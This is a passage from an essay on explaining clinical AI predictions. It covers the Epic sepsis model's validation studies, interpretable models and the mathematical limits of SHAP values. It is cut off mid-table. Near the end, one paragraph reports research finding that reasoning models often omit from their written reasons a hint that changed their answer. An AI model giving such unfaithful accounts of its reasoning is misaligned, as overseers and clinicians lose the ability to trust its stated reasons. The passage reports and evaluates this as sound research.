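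Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that this demand could mean two things. It may require every decision to rest on knowledge of how the AI works, in which case it faces the same objections as other calls for explainability, including that much human medical decision-making is also opaque. Or it may mean that the public is owed reasons for allowing a particular AI in hospitals. A regulator can give those reasons by examining the AI's accuracy and safety, without anyone having to explain individual outputs.

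The second reading seems right for the decision to license a tool. It is less useful to the woman in Ibrahim and Hudson's invented case, who would want to know why the software rated *her* as low risk. Da Silva is also careful about scope, defending the use of "at least lower risk" opaque tools after rigorous testing, and a sepsis alarm may not be one of those tools.

### What testing found in the Epic sepsis model

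Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a regularly updated score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

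Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67 per cent). It set off alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget, a technology news site, that staff might otherwise have missed these patients, and objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model.

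Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Prasad (2023) reports that a senior author of one such study later named antibiotic orders as a key input to the model. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to be useful.

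*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The study scored the same model three times, each time excluding more of its late predictions. The strictest test kept only predictions made before staff had ordered any antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
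|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's seemingly good performance fell to no better than chance when it could not use information about what the doctors had already done.

Testing revealed the fault, and a better-designed test located it. Knowing the model's inputs helped researchers interpret the result, and someone who had questioned those inputs before release might have noticed the problem sooner. It is less clear that a SHAP chart would have helped anyone do so. Unlike a priest's visit, an antibiotic order looks sensible in a ranking of features for a patient with sepsis. The problem was the timing of the order, which a bar on a SHAP chart does not show.

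Epic released a new version in 2022. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, that work on it had begun in February 2021, months before the Michigan study came out. The spokesperson also said it used the current international definition of sepsis. According to company documents obtained by the health news site STAT, Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data first.

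In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alarms were still common. When the alert was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Catching that 60 per cent required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a single national threshold would have worked badly in at least one of them.

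Testing protects patients only if hospitals act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

### Good averages and unusual patients

A test result describes a group, but a doctor treats one patient at a time. Suppose 100 patients in the hospital with the two-input model have both high lactate and low blood pressure, and 65 of them deteriorate. The model's prediction of 0.65 is exactly right for the group. But suppose 20 of the 100 have had low blood pressure for years without harm, and only 5 of those deteriorate, compared with 60 of the other 80. The true risks are then 25 per cent and 75 per cent, so the model overestimates the risk by 40 percentage points for every patient in the smaller group, and the overall test would not show this.

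Supporters of testing can answer that the hospital should check the smaller group separately. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and saw no major sign that the new Epic model worked unusually badly for any group because of those characteristics alone. But a hospital can check only groups that it has thought of, that its records identify and that contain enough patients for a meaningful result. A doctor at the bedside may know something about a patient that isn't in the record. SHAP would not reveal the error in this example either, because it would give low blood pressure the same 0.25 for all 100 patients. It would only show the doctor that blood pressure had affected the prediction, and the doctor would have to judge from other knowledge of the patient whether it should have.

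According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues argue instead that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about an individual patient in daily practice, and that the best reason to want an explanation is to improve care for later patients.

Test results also depend on what the testers count as success. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the onset of sepsis under the standard definition. A model can predict that onset accurately and still alert staff hours after they would have wanted to act.

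A trial that measures what happens to patients avoids much of this difficulty, and its results can point to a different conclusion. In 2022, before Epic released its new version, doctors at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland published a randomised study of the Epic warning system in their emergency department. When staff could see the warnings, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The study covered only one department and the hospital reported its own results, but it suggests that a model with a poor AUC elsewhere can still help where staff use it well.

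This view would replace a SHAP cut-off with a licence for a named use and a performance test for that use. The hospital with the two-input model would run it silently on its own wards, counting only predictions made before staff had noticed the problem. It would set minimum levels for the share of deteriorating patients caught and the share of alerts that were right, then repeat the test as its patients and practices changed. A high-risk tool would also need a trial against usual care. These minimum levels are still numerical thresholds, and choosing them takes judgement, but patient outcomes can show whether a threshold was a bad choice.

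### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones instead. Using an interpretable model removes any doubt about whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Babic and colleagues, who cite Rudin, criticize post hoc explanations and largely exempt interpretable models.

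The best-known example is a 1990s pneumonia project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, partly so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

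Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they received extra treatment. A hospital that used predictions based on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. The researchers had to assume that the neural network had learned the same pattern, perhaps along with others nobody could see, and they preferred a less accurate model they could read.

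An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the model would have predicted their survival correctly and scored well. By contrast, testing did reveal the Epic model's fault. A prospective trial might have exposed the asthma problem, but only after sending some of those patients home.

London argues instead that the model in this example correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question. London would restrict each system to the task on which someone has validated it. That rule is sound, but someone has to notice that the two questions differ, and here people noticed because they could read the model.

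Caruana and colleagues recommended a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a limited number of terms for pairs of features. On the pneumonia data, it predicted about as well as models that combine many trees. A doctor can inspect and change the asthma term, but the new value has to come from medical knowledge because the records contain little about asthma patients who went without the extra care.

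Like the priest's visits, asthma is a named feature, so SHAP might also have exposed the pattern. The example therefore supports inspecting models in general more than it supports any one method. An interpretable model still has an advantage, because a reader can go through every term and correct one directly.

### Accuracy on hospital tables

How much accuracy a hospital gives up by choosing a readable model depends on the data. Babic and colleagues, citing Rudin, accept that complex models may do little better than simple ones when the data are well structured and the features are meaningful. Boosted trees beat linear models in tests by Lundberg and colleagues, but linear models are only one, rather limited kind of readable model.

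The two-input model shows where the difference can arise. A points score that starts at 0.05 and adds 0.20 for high lactate and 0.10 for low blood pressure gets three of the four predictions right. For a patient with both signs, it gives 0.35 instead of 0.65, so an alert set at 0.50 does not sound for the patients who need it most. Adding the line "both signs present: add 0.30" makes the score match the original model exactly. This repair is easy because two features form only one pair. The 22 features of the ImmunoScore form 231 pairs, and a score with 22 single terms and 231 pair terms would be too long to read at a bedside, so developers of readable models have to find the few combinations that matter.

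Epic's first sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and is normally counted as readable. The second version uses boosted trees and did better at all four health systems. But Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis, altered the inputs and let each hospital tune the model on its own patients, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the trees. Results from Kamran and colleagues suggest that the inputs may matter a great deal. Their own simple logistic regression, which did not use clinicians' orders, came close to the first Epic model before patients met the criteria for sepsis (0.60 against 0.62) and slightly ahead of it before treatment began (0.51 against 0.47). A fair comparison would train both types of model on the same patients, features and outcome, then test them in a hospital whose data was not used to train either.

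Using a readable type of model also does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. The first Epic model was of this type, but it was proprietary, and its faults became widely known only after outside researchers checked its scores against patients' outcomes.

Some authors would accept a loss of accuracy in return for interpretability. London has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because the extra errors harm patients. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against that charge, arguing that a system's benefit depends on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so the most accurate model may not do the most good.

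For software that detects abnormal heart rhythms from an electrocardiogram, Babic and colleagues would choose a more accurate model over a more interpretable one. They would accept lower accuracy in one situation. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one, they think it should use an interpretable model from the start, because fairness requires that people can know the procedure in advance. *"Just" accuracy?* likewise argues that accuracy alone cannot justify the way AI allocates medical resources.

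This second view would replace a SHAP cut-off with a rule about the model itself. A developer would have to use an interpretable model and disclose it, unless a complex one performed clearly better on the same patients. An inspector could then read the interpretable model's calculation instead of grading an explanation of it. Someone would still have to decide how large an improvement justifies an opaque model and how many terms in a model a doctor can be expected to follow.

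Readable models also work best on tables of named measurements. A points score can use "lactate above 4", but the raw inputs to an image model are pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a radiologist. Free-text notes pose a similar problem, because a model that gives every word its own weight can have thousands of terms, and the meaning of "sepsis" changes when "no sign of" comes before it. People or other software can first turn the image or note into named findings, and a readable score can then be applied to those. But if software does the first step, that step may be as opaque as the model the score was meant to replace, and the hospital will have to test it.

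## What SHAP shows about a model's reasoning

A hospital that keeps a complex model and shows SHAP values beside each score can see how SHAP divides the whole score among the model's features. The division depends on which reference patients are chosen and how a feature is treated as absent. Anyone who makes the same choices and carries out the full calculation gets the same numbers.

SHAP values show more when a model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, so the effect of lactate never depends on blood pressure. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg showed in 2023 that each SHAP value in an additive model is exactly that feature's own term minus that term's average. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses this result. For example, the points score starts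 at 0.05 and adds 0.20 for high lactate and 0.10 for low blood pressure. For a patient with both signs, compared with a patient who has neither, the SHAP values are 0.20 and 0.10. If the first patient's blood pressure were normal, the score would fall by exactly 0.10.

The two-input model is not additive, because it adds another 0.30 when both signs are present. Hospitals often choose complex models because they can capture such combinations, but these combinations make SHAP values harder to interpret.

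### The choice of reference patients

The patient with both signs has a predicted risk of 0.65. So far, the reference has been a patient with neither sign. Other references give different SHAP values for the same patient, model and prediction.

| Reference patient | Base value | Lactate | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither sign | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| high lactate only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
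| low pressure only | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the second row, lactate gets zero because both patients have high lactate, so it cannot account for any difference in their risk. Low pressure gets the whole 0.40. Every row is correct, but the first explains why this patient's risk is higher than that of a patient with neither sign, and the second explains why it is higher than that of a patient with high lactate alone.

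In practice the reference is usually a group, and each SHAP value is an average over its members. Suppose that, of 100 patients on a general ward, 70 have neither sign, 10 have only high lactate, 10 have only low pressure and 10 have both. Against that group, the SHAP value is 0.295 for lactate and 0.215 for low pressure. Of 100 patients in an intensive care unit, 10 might have neither sign, 40 only high lactate, 10 only low pressure and 40 both. Against that group, the values are 0.085 for lactate and 0.185 for low pressure, so low pressure replaces lactate at the top of the chart.

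*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) explains that the reference data define what it means for a feature to be absent. A doctor who doesn't know which patients are in the reference data cannot tell what comparison a SHAP chart shows.

### Two ways to remove a feature

SHAP also needs a rule for replacing a feature that it treats as absent. Suppose a model uses haemoglobin and haematocrit, two blood measurements that normally rise and fall together. To remove a patient's haematocrit, the software can draw a replacement value from all the reference patients, whatever their haemoglobin, which is called the marginal or interventional approach. Or it can draw only from reference patients with similar haemoglobin, which is called the conditional or observational approach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this choice as often the most consequential one in methods based on Shapley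 values.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that both methods give the same result when features are uncorrelated. When laboratory values are correlated, drawing them independently can combine the haemoglobin of a severely anaemic patient with the haematocrit of a healthy one. No real patient has that combination, and the model saw nothing like it in training, but the model's output for it is still used to calculate the SHAP values.

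Conditional drawing keeps the combinations realistic, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. For example, a model for the same 100 ward patients might ignore blood pressure and give a risk of 0.45 with high lactate and 0.05 without. The average risk is 0.13, so for a patient with both high lactate and low pressure, SHAP divides the difference of 0.32 between the two signs. Independent drawing gives all of it to lactate. Conditional drawing gives 0.26 to lactate and 0.06 to low pressure, because half of the patients with low pressure also have high lactate, so low pressure raises the expected risk. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raised both difficulties and advised using such explanations only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

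The difference can be large enough to reverse a sign. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) works through a model with two measurements, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's output is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and the correlation between the measurements is ρ. With conditional drawing, the SHAP value of the second measurement is

φ₂ = x₂ + x₁x₂/2 + (ρ/2)(x₂ + x₂² − x₁ − x₁² − 1)

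For a patient with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, this gives +1.0 if the measurements are uncorrelated and −1.5 if their correlation is 0.8, even though the model is the same. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected second measurement for a patient whose first is 2 is about 1.6. The actual value of 0.5 is well below that, so learning it lowers the expected output, even though a higher-than-average value raises the model's output. With independent drawing, the value for the same correlated data is +0.6.

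*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right method depends on what the user wants to know. Independent drawing better showed loan applicants which features to change to get a different decision from the model. For biologists looking for the genes behind an outcome, conditional drawing found more of them when the model used only a few genes. A doctor deciding whether to trust a score is more like the loan applicant, because the doctor needs to know what the model did with this patient's data.

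Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP was conditional, but *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that independent drawing has become dominant in recent research and that the most widely used software relies on it. Most clinical SHAP charts therefore probably depend partly on how the model treats patients who could not exist. Some newer versions of SHAP avoid this, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that they need additional models or assumptions that are often impractical in systems that must respond quickly to many requests.

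### A value of zero for every real patient

Developers often average the size of each feature's SHAP values over many patients and drop the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this can go wrong, because even a feature with a SHAP value of exactly zero for every real patient can affect the model's output for those patients.

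Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example with two features in which all the real data, when plotted, lie on a ring. The model's output varies with the first feature around the ring, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. SHAP draws the two features independently, pairing the first feature of one point with the second feature of another, so it also runs the model at points off the ring, where there are no data. The researchers used linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of constraints, to choose outputs at those points that cancel the feature's effect on the ring.

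Suppose a model predicts risk from age and temperature, and the hospital using it has four equally common kinds of patient: younger with a normal temperature, younger with a fever, older with a normal temperature, and older with a low temperature.

| | Low temperature | Normal temperature | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.10 (no such patients) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 65 or over | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 (no such patients) |

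Among real patients, only temperature affects the risk, which is 0.40 if temperature is normal and 0.50 if it isn't. The patient in this example is younger and has a fever. The base value, the average over the four real groups, is 0.45.

- If temperature joins first, SHAP averages the risk of a fever over both ages, 0.50 and 0.10, and gets 0.30. Temperature adds 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15.
- If age joins first, SHAP averages the top row, in which half of the reference patients have a normal temperature and a quarter have each of the others. This gives 0.35, and temperature then adds 0.50 − 0.35 = +0.15.

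The average of −0.15 and +0.15 is zero. The values also cancel for the other three groups, so temperature gets zero for everyone. Age gets +0.05 for this patient and −0.05 for a younger patient with a normal temperature, although both are in the same age group. A developer who trusted these values would drop the only feature that separates the real patients by risk.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that a model's output does not depend on a feature if that feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the values in the data, including combinations that no real patient has. To include those combinations, they shuffle each column of the data table separately before calculating and averaging the SHAP values. This pairs one patient's age with another's temperature, for example. In the example above, shuffling raises temperature's average SHAP size from zero to 0.075.

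The remedy also gives a loose guarantee for small averages. If a model with *d* features has outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average SHAP size on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. For a model with 22 features, guaranteeing a typical error below 10 percentage points would require an average SHAP size of about 0.00002. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to make the common practice of dropping features based on SHAP safer, but they do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for this.

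The ring was constructed deliberately, so it proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens in trained clinical models. Developers could also exploit the same gap to hide what a model does.

### Two models with the same SHAP values

SHAP can also fail to show what the model would predict if one finding were different, which is the question a doctor is most likely to ask. The second model below gives different risks for patients with only one sign.

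| High lactate | Low blood pressure | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| yes | no | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| no | yes | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| yes | yes | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the second model, lactate adds 0.55 if it joins first and 0.15 if it joins last, so its SHAP value for the patient with both signs is again 0.35. Low pressure adds 0.45 if first and 0.05 if last, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The two models would therefore produce identical charts for this patient.

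Suppose the doctor wants to discount this patient's harmless, long-standing low pressure. With normal pressure, the original model's risk estimate falls to 0.25 and the alert stops, but the second model's falls only to 0.60, so the alert continues. Subtracting the SHAP value of 0.25 from 0.65 gives 0.40, which is wrong for both models. This weakens Amann and colleagues' argument that a list of contributing factors lets a doctor check a recommendation. The doctor can see from the chart that pressure contributed to the risk estimate, but not whether the alert would have sounded without it.

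*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a much more general result. It covers any method that is complete, meaning that the values add up to the prediction minus the average, and linear, which here means that a feature in an additive model gets the value it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks, are both complete and linear.

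The theorem treats the user's question as a test between two possibilities, for example that raising a feature slightly would raise the prediction, or that it would lower it. The user sees only the feature's SHAP value. Sensitivity and specificity here are the chances of identifying each possibility correctly, taken over the worst case among all the models under consideration. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, the theorem states that

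sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1, so without further assumptions about the model, the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

In a model with one feature, the SHAP value is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. If a lactate of 4 gives a risk of 0.30 and the average risk is 0.10, the SHAP value is +0.20. This doesn't show whether the risk is rising, falling or flat as lactate passes 4, because the value depends on predictions for patients whose lactate is far from 4. A positive SHAP value therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction, and changing a feature whose SHAP value is zero could still change the prediction.

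Bilodeau and colleagues found a published analysis of clinical trials in which Shapley values near zero were wrongly taken to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

The theorem requires a class of models that can take almost any shape made of straight pieces, as neural networks can. Linear models are too simple to qualify. Boosted trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them either, although the two-input example shows that the problem doesn't depend on slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the sign of the SHAP value gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time even for a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve.

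A worst-case theorem leaves open whether ordinary models behave better, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, some of tables and some of images, and examined 20 cases per dataset. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range to measure how the model responded, then checked whether the explanations could have predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both on the direction of the response and on whether the model was sensitive to the feature. On the simple tables, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the patient's values could do better, including LIME and the gradient, which is the slope of the output at those values.

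Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. Babic and colleagues suggest a simple version of this, that doctors should be able to change the inputs. For the patient with both signs, running the model once more with normal pressure would show which of the two models the hospital has.

### A dispute over what importance means

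Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to SHAP on different grounds. Their paper *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) began a series arguing that the definition of SHAP values is faulty, even when software calculates them exactly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is present, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. If feature 1 is absent, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is present and −0.5 when it is absent.

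A feature can have a SHAP value of zero even when it alone determines the model's output. In one example, a model has two features, both present in the case being explained, and all four combinations are equally common in the reference data. The average output is 0.75, but the output is always 1 when feature 1 is present, whatever the value of feature 2. Adding feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25 and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so these average to a SHAP value of zero. Adding feature 2 first raises the expected output by 0.50 and adding it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

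Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output. Feature 1 is relevant by this definition and feature 2 is not, so they consider the SHAP values misleading. They have built similar examples with models whose output varies smoothly, so the problem is not limited to small artificial tables.

Relevance and SHAP arguably measure different things. SHAP correctly divides the difference between the output and the average of 0.75 among the features here. But Létoffé and colleagues point out that earlier work on Shapley explanations took a value of zero to mean that a feature had no importance for the prediction, and a doctor reading a chart would probably make the same mistake. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem without rejecting Shapley values. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, leaving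 an influential feature with a value at or near zero.

Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP's popularity does not establish its rigour. They quote a paper that defends SHAP by pointing to its wide use in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. Some researchers suggest having experts check the results, but Létoffé and colleagues think this is error-prone for complex models, and it would be hard for an expert to notice that a plausible chart is wrong.

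Their own solution keeps Shapley's rule but changes the quantity divided among the features, as *The Explanation Game* (2025) also does. A set of features scores 1 if fixing their values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For the alert in the two-input model, lactate and low pressure get half each, because only the two signs together guarantee a risk above 0.50. This split correctly shows that the alert needs both signs, but no longer shows how much each one changes the risk.

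Létoffé and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. They report essentially no correlation. This fits the digits, where the average overlap was about zero, and several of the tables, but the average overlap on a small table of flower measurements was 0.84. Because the two methods define importance differently, a low overlap can't show which ranking would help a doctor more.

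### Reading a heart-disease chart

Günther and colleagues show how these problems could mislead a doctor. In their example, a model predicts whether a 43-year-old patient has chronic heart disease, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. A plot of age against its SHAP value shows that most patients aged about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, while the value for a 53-year-old is zero. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if they were ten years older.

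A SHAP value that rises with a feature across patients does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise a particular patient's predicted risk. In one plot, the SHAP value for age rises with age among similar patients, but when Günther and colleagues changed only one patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The plot shows the SHAP values for age alone, and changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. In another plot, patients of almost the same age had SHAP values of opposite signs, so one patient's value was a poor guide to another's.

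The two-input model has the same problem. If the reference is a patient with neither sign, the SHAP value for lactate is zero for a patient with only low pressure and 0.35 for a patient with both signs. The difference suggests that high lactate would raise the first patient's risk by 0.35, but it would raise it by 0.50, from 0.15 to 0.65. The other 0.15 is added to the SHAP value for low pressure, which increases from 0.10 to 0.25 although the pressure has not changed.

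Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides the explanation should check it first and attach an "explanation card" stating which conclusions are safe. For the heart model, the card shows a plot of the SHAP values for age for the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. Each of these patients' ages is then changed and the model is run again, and two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to estimate how a change in age would affect the prediction. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the plot does not show this.

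Some theory supports the card. In a small region where each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature, the model is close to additive, so the simple reading is approximately right. Günther and colleagues also proved that SHAP values carry information about the model if they are guaranteed to vary little among similar patients. But they have not tested whether doctors make fewer mistakes with the cards, and they admit that the SHAP version is rather technical. The dotted lines, its most useful part, come from rerunning the model and would be informative even without the SHAP values.

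A doctor might also take the chart to show what causes heart disease. Günther and colleagues warn against this in a footnote, and the technical vocabulary makes the mistake easier. Independent drawing is called "interventional" because the software intervenes on the model's inputs, not on the patient, as a drug that raises blood pressure does. If such a drug returns the reading to normal in the patient with both signs, the model's predicted risk falls from 0.65 to 0.25, but the patient's real risk may hardly change if the infection that lowered the pressure is still there. Similarly, a chart showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia would have described the model accurately but been dangerous to use as a guide to treatment.

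SHAP explains the number the model produced from the data it received, even if the data are wrong or the model has learned a false pattern, so a sensible-looking chart does not show that the prediction is sound. If someone enters a lactate of 1.2 as 12, the model may predict a high risk, and SHAP will correctly attribute most of it to lactate. A doctor who remembers the original result can catch the error, but one who sees only the chart will find the false alarm convincing.

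### Pixels, words and written reasons

All of this is harder with images because the features are usually single pixels. In image experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, every method tested did about as well as random guessing, including the local methods that had done better on tabular data.

Removing a pixel is also hard. A common method is to replace it with black, but black on a chest X-ray normally means air, so blacking out part of the lung is not the same as leaving it out. Drawing each pixel independently from other patients' X-rays would produce speckled images that no X-ray machine makes. Removing a hospital's mark from the corner of the image and running the model again is a more direct way than SHAP to test whether the model relies on that mark.

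Scoring groups of features may explain a model better than scoring each feature separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, and that group scores can succeed where individual scores fail. It proposes neural networks that learn the groups during training. A radiologist can judge a highlighted patch of lung more easily than a thousand separate pixels, but someone still has to check that the model uses the patch as the display suggests.

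A word means more on its own than a pixel does, but its meaning also depends on the words around it. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 for a note that says "no sepsis". It also gives 0.10 for an empty note and for "no" alone, but 0.50 for "sepsis" alone. The SHAP values are then +0.20 for "sepsis" and −0.20 for "no". These values are calculated correctly, but the chart shows "sepsis" raising the risk in a note that rules sepsis out. A doctor would read "no sepsis" as one phrase, but in a longer note the chart might rank the two words far apart.

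Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, pose another difficulty because they write text instead of returning a single risk estimate. SHAP can only divide a number among the model's inputs, so an analyst must first choose one, such as the probability that the next word is "sepsis". The SHAP values for that word may explain little of the rest of a long answer.

Such a model can also write out its reasons, which are easier to read than a chart. But the model generates those reasons too, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning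 about 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. The questions were not clinical decisions, and both models are now old, so the rates may differ for current systems.

A hospital could run the same kind of test on its own notes by adding or removing an earlier doctor's suspected diagnosis, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, and the written reasons include only the laboratory results, they omit something that affected the answer.

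## Whether a fixed number can separate good explanations from bad

Hospitals could accept SHAP's limits if staff had a numerical cut-off for deciding which explanations to trust. The cut-off is useful only if explanations above it are better than those below it in some way that matters to patients.

### A minimum size

Suppose staff may use an output only if at least one feature has a SHAP value of 0.30 or more. If the reference is a patient with neither sign, the rule sorts the four kinds of patient in the two-input model like this:

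| Patient | Predicted risk | Largest SHAP value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither sign | 0.05 | 0 | fail |
| low pressure only | 0.15 | 0.10 | fail |
| high lactate only | 0.25 | 0.20 | fail |
| both signs | 0.65 | 0.35 | pass |

The patient with high lactate alone fails the rule even though the explanation is exact. The rule also passes all the patients who trigger the alert at a risk of 0.50 and no others, so in this example it adds nothing to the alert threshold.

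This happens because SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. Two values that add up to 0.60 cannot both be below 0.30, so in this model any prediction that is 0.60 above the base value must pass, even if it is wrong. In larger models, the largest SHAP value tracks this difference less closely. If 22 features share a total of 0.60 equally, each gets about 0.027, and the output fails even if the prediction is right. Large positive and negative values can also cancel, so a prediction close to the base value can pass.

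A confident error can therefore pass the cut-off easily. Suppose a patient's only real sign is low blood pressure, but someone types a normal lactate of 1.2 as 12. With the correct entry, the model would have predicted 0.15, and the output would have been withheld because its largest SHAP value was only 0.10. The typing error raises the prediction to 0.65 and lactate's SHAP value to 0.35, so the wrong prediction passes.

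The result also depends on the reference patients. When these are the 100 patients on the general ward, lactate's value for the patient with both signs is 0.295, so the same output narrowly fails.

Changing the unit moves the values much further. On the log-odds scale, even the patient with high lactate alone has a value of 1.85, far above 0.30. A regulator could not fix this by converting the cut-off, because the conversion depends on the starting risk. A rise in risk from 1 to 5 per cent is 1.65 on the log-odds scale, while a rise from 50 to 80 per cent is only 1.39. A minimum of 1.5 would therefore accept the rise of 4 percentage points and reject the rise of 30.

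Developers use size cut-offs to decide what to display. *NEURON* (2026), a system that turns a clinical model's SHAP values into written explanations, includes only features with a value of at least 0.01. This keeps the text short, but the omitted values can add up. If a model had 22 features with values of 0.009 each, the text would omit all of them, even though they total almost 0.20.

### One measurement in two columns

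A minimum share mostly avoids the problem of units, but it depends on how the developers arrange the data. Suppose the hospital stores lactate in two columns, one for laboratory results and one for results from a bedside machine, and the two always agree. If the developers retrain the model on both columns, it might learn to count lactate as high when either column is high, or only when both are. Either way, it gives every real patient the same risk as before.

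For the patient with both signs, the SHAP values change:

| Version of the model | Laboratory lactate | Bedside lactate | Low pressure | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one lactate column | 0.35 | – | 0.25 | 58% |
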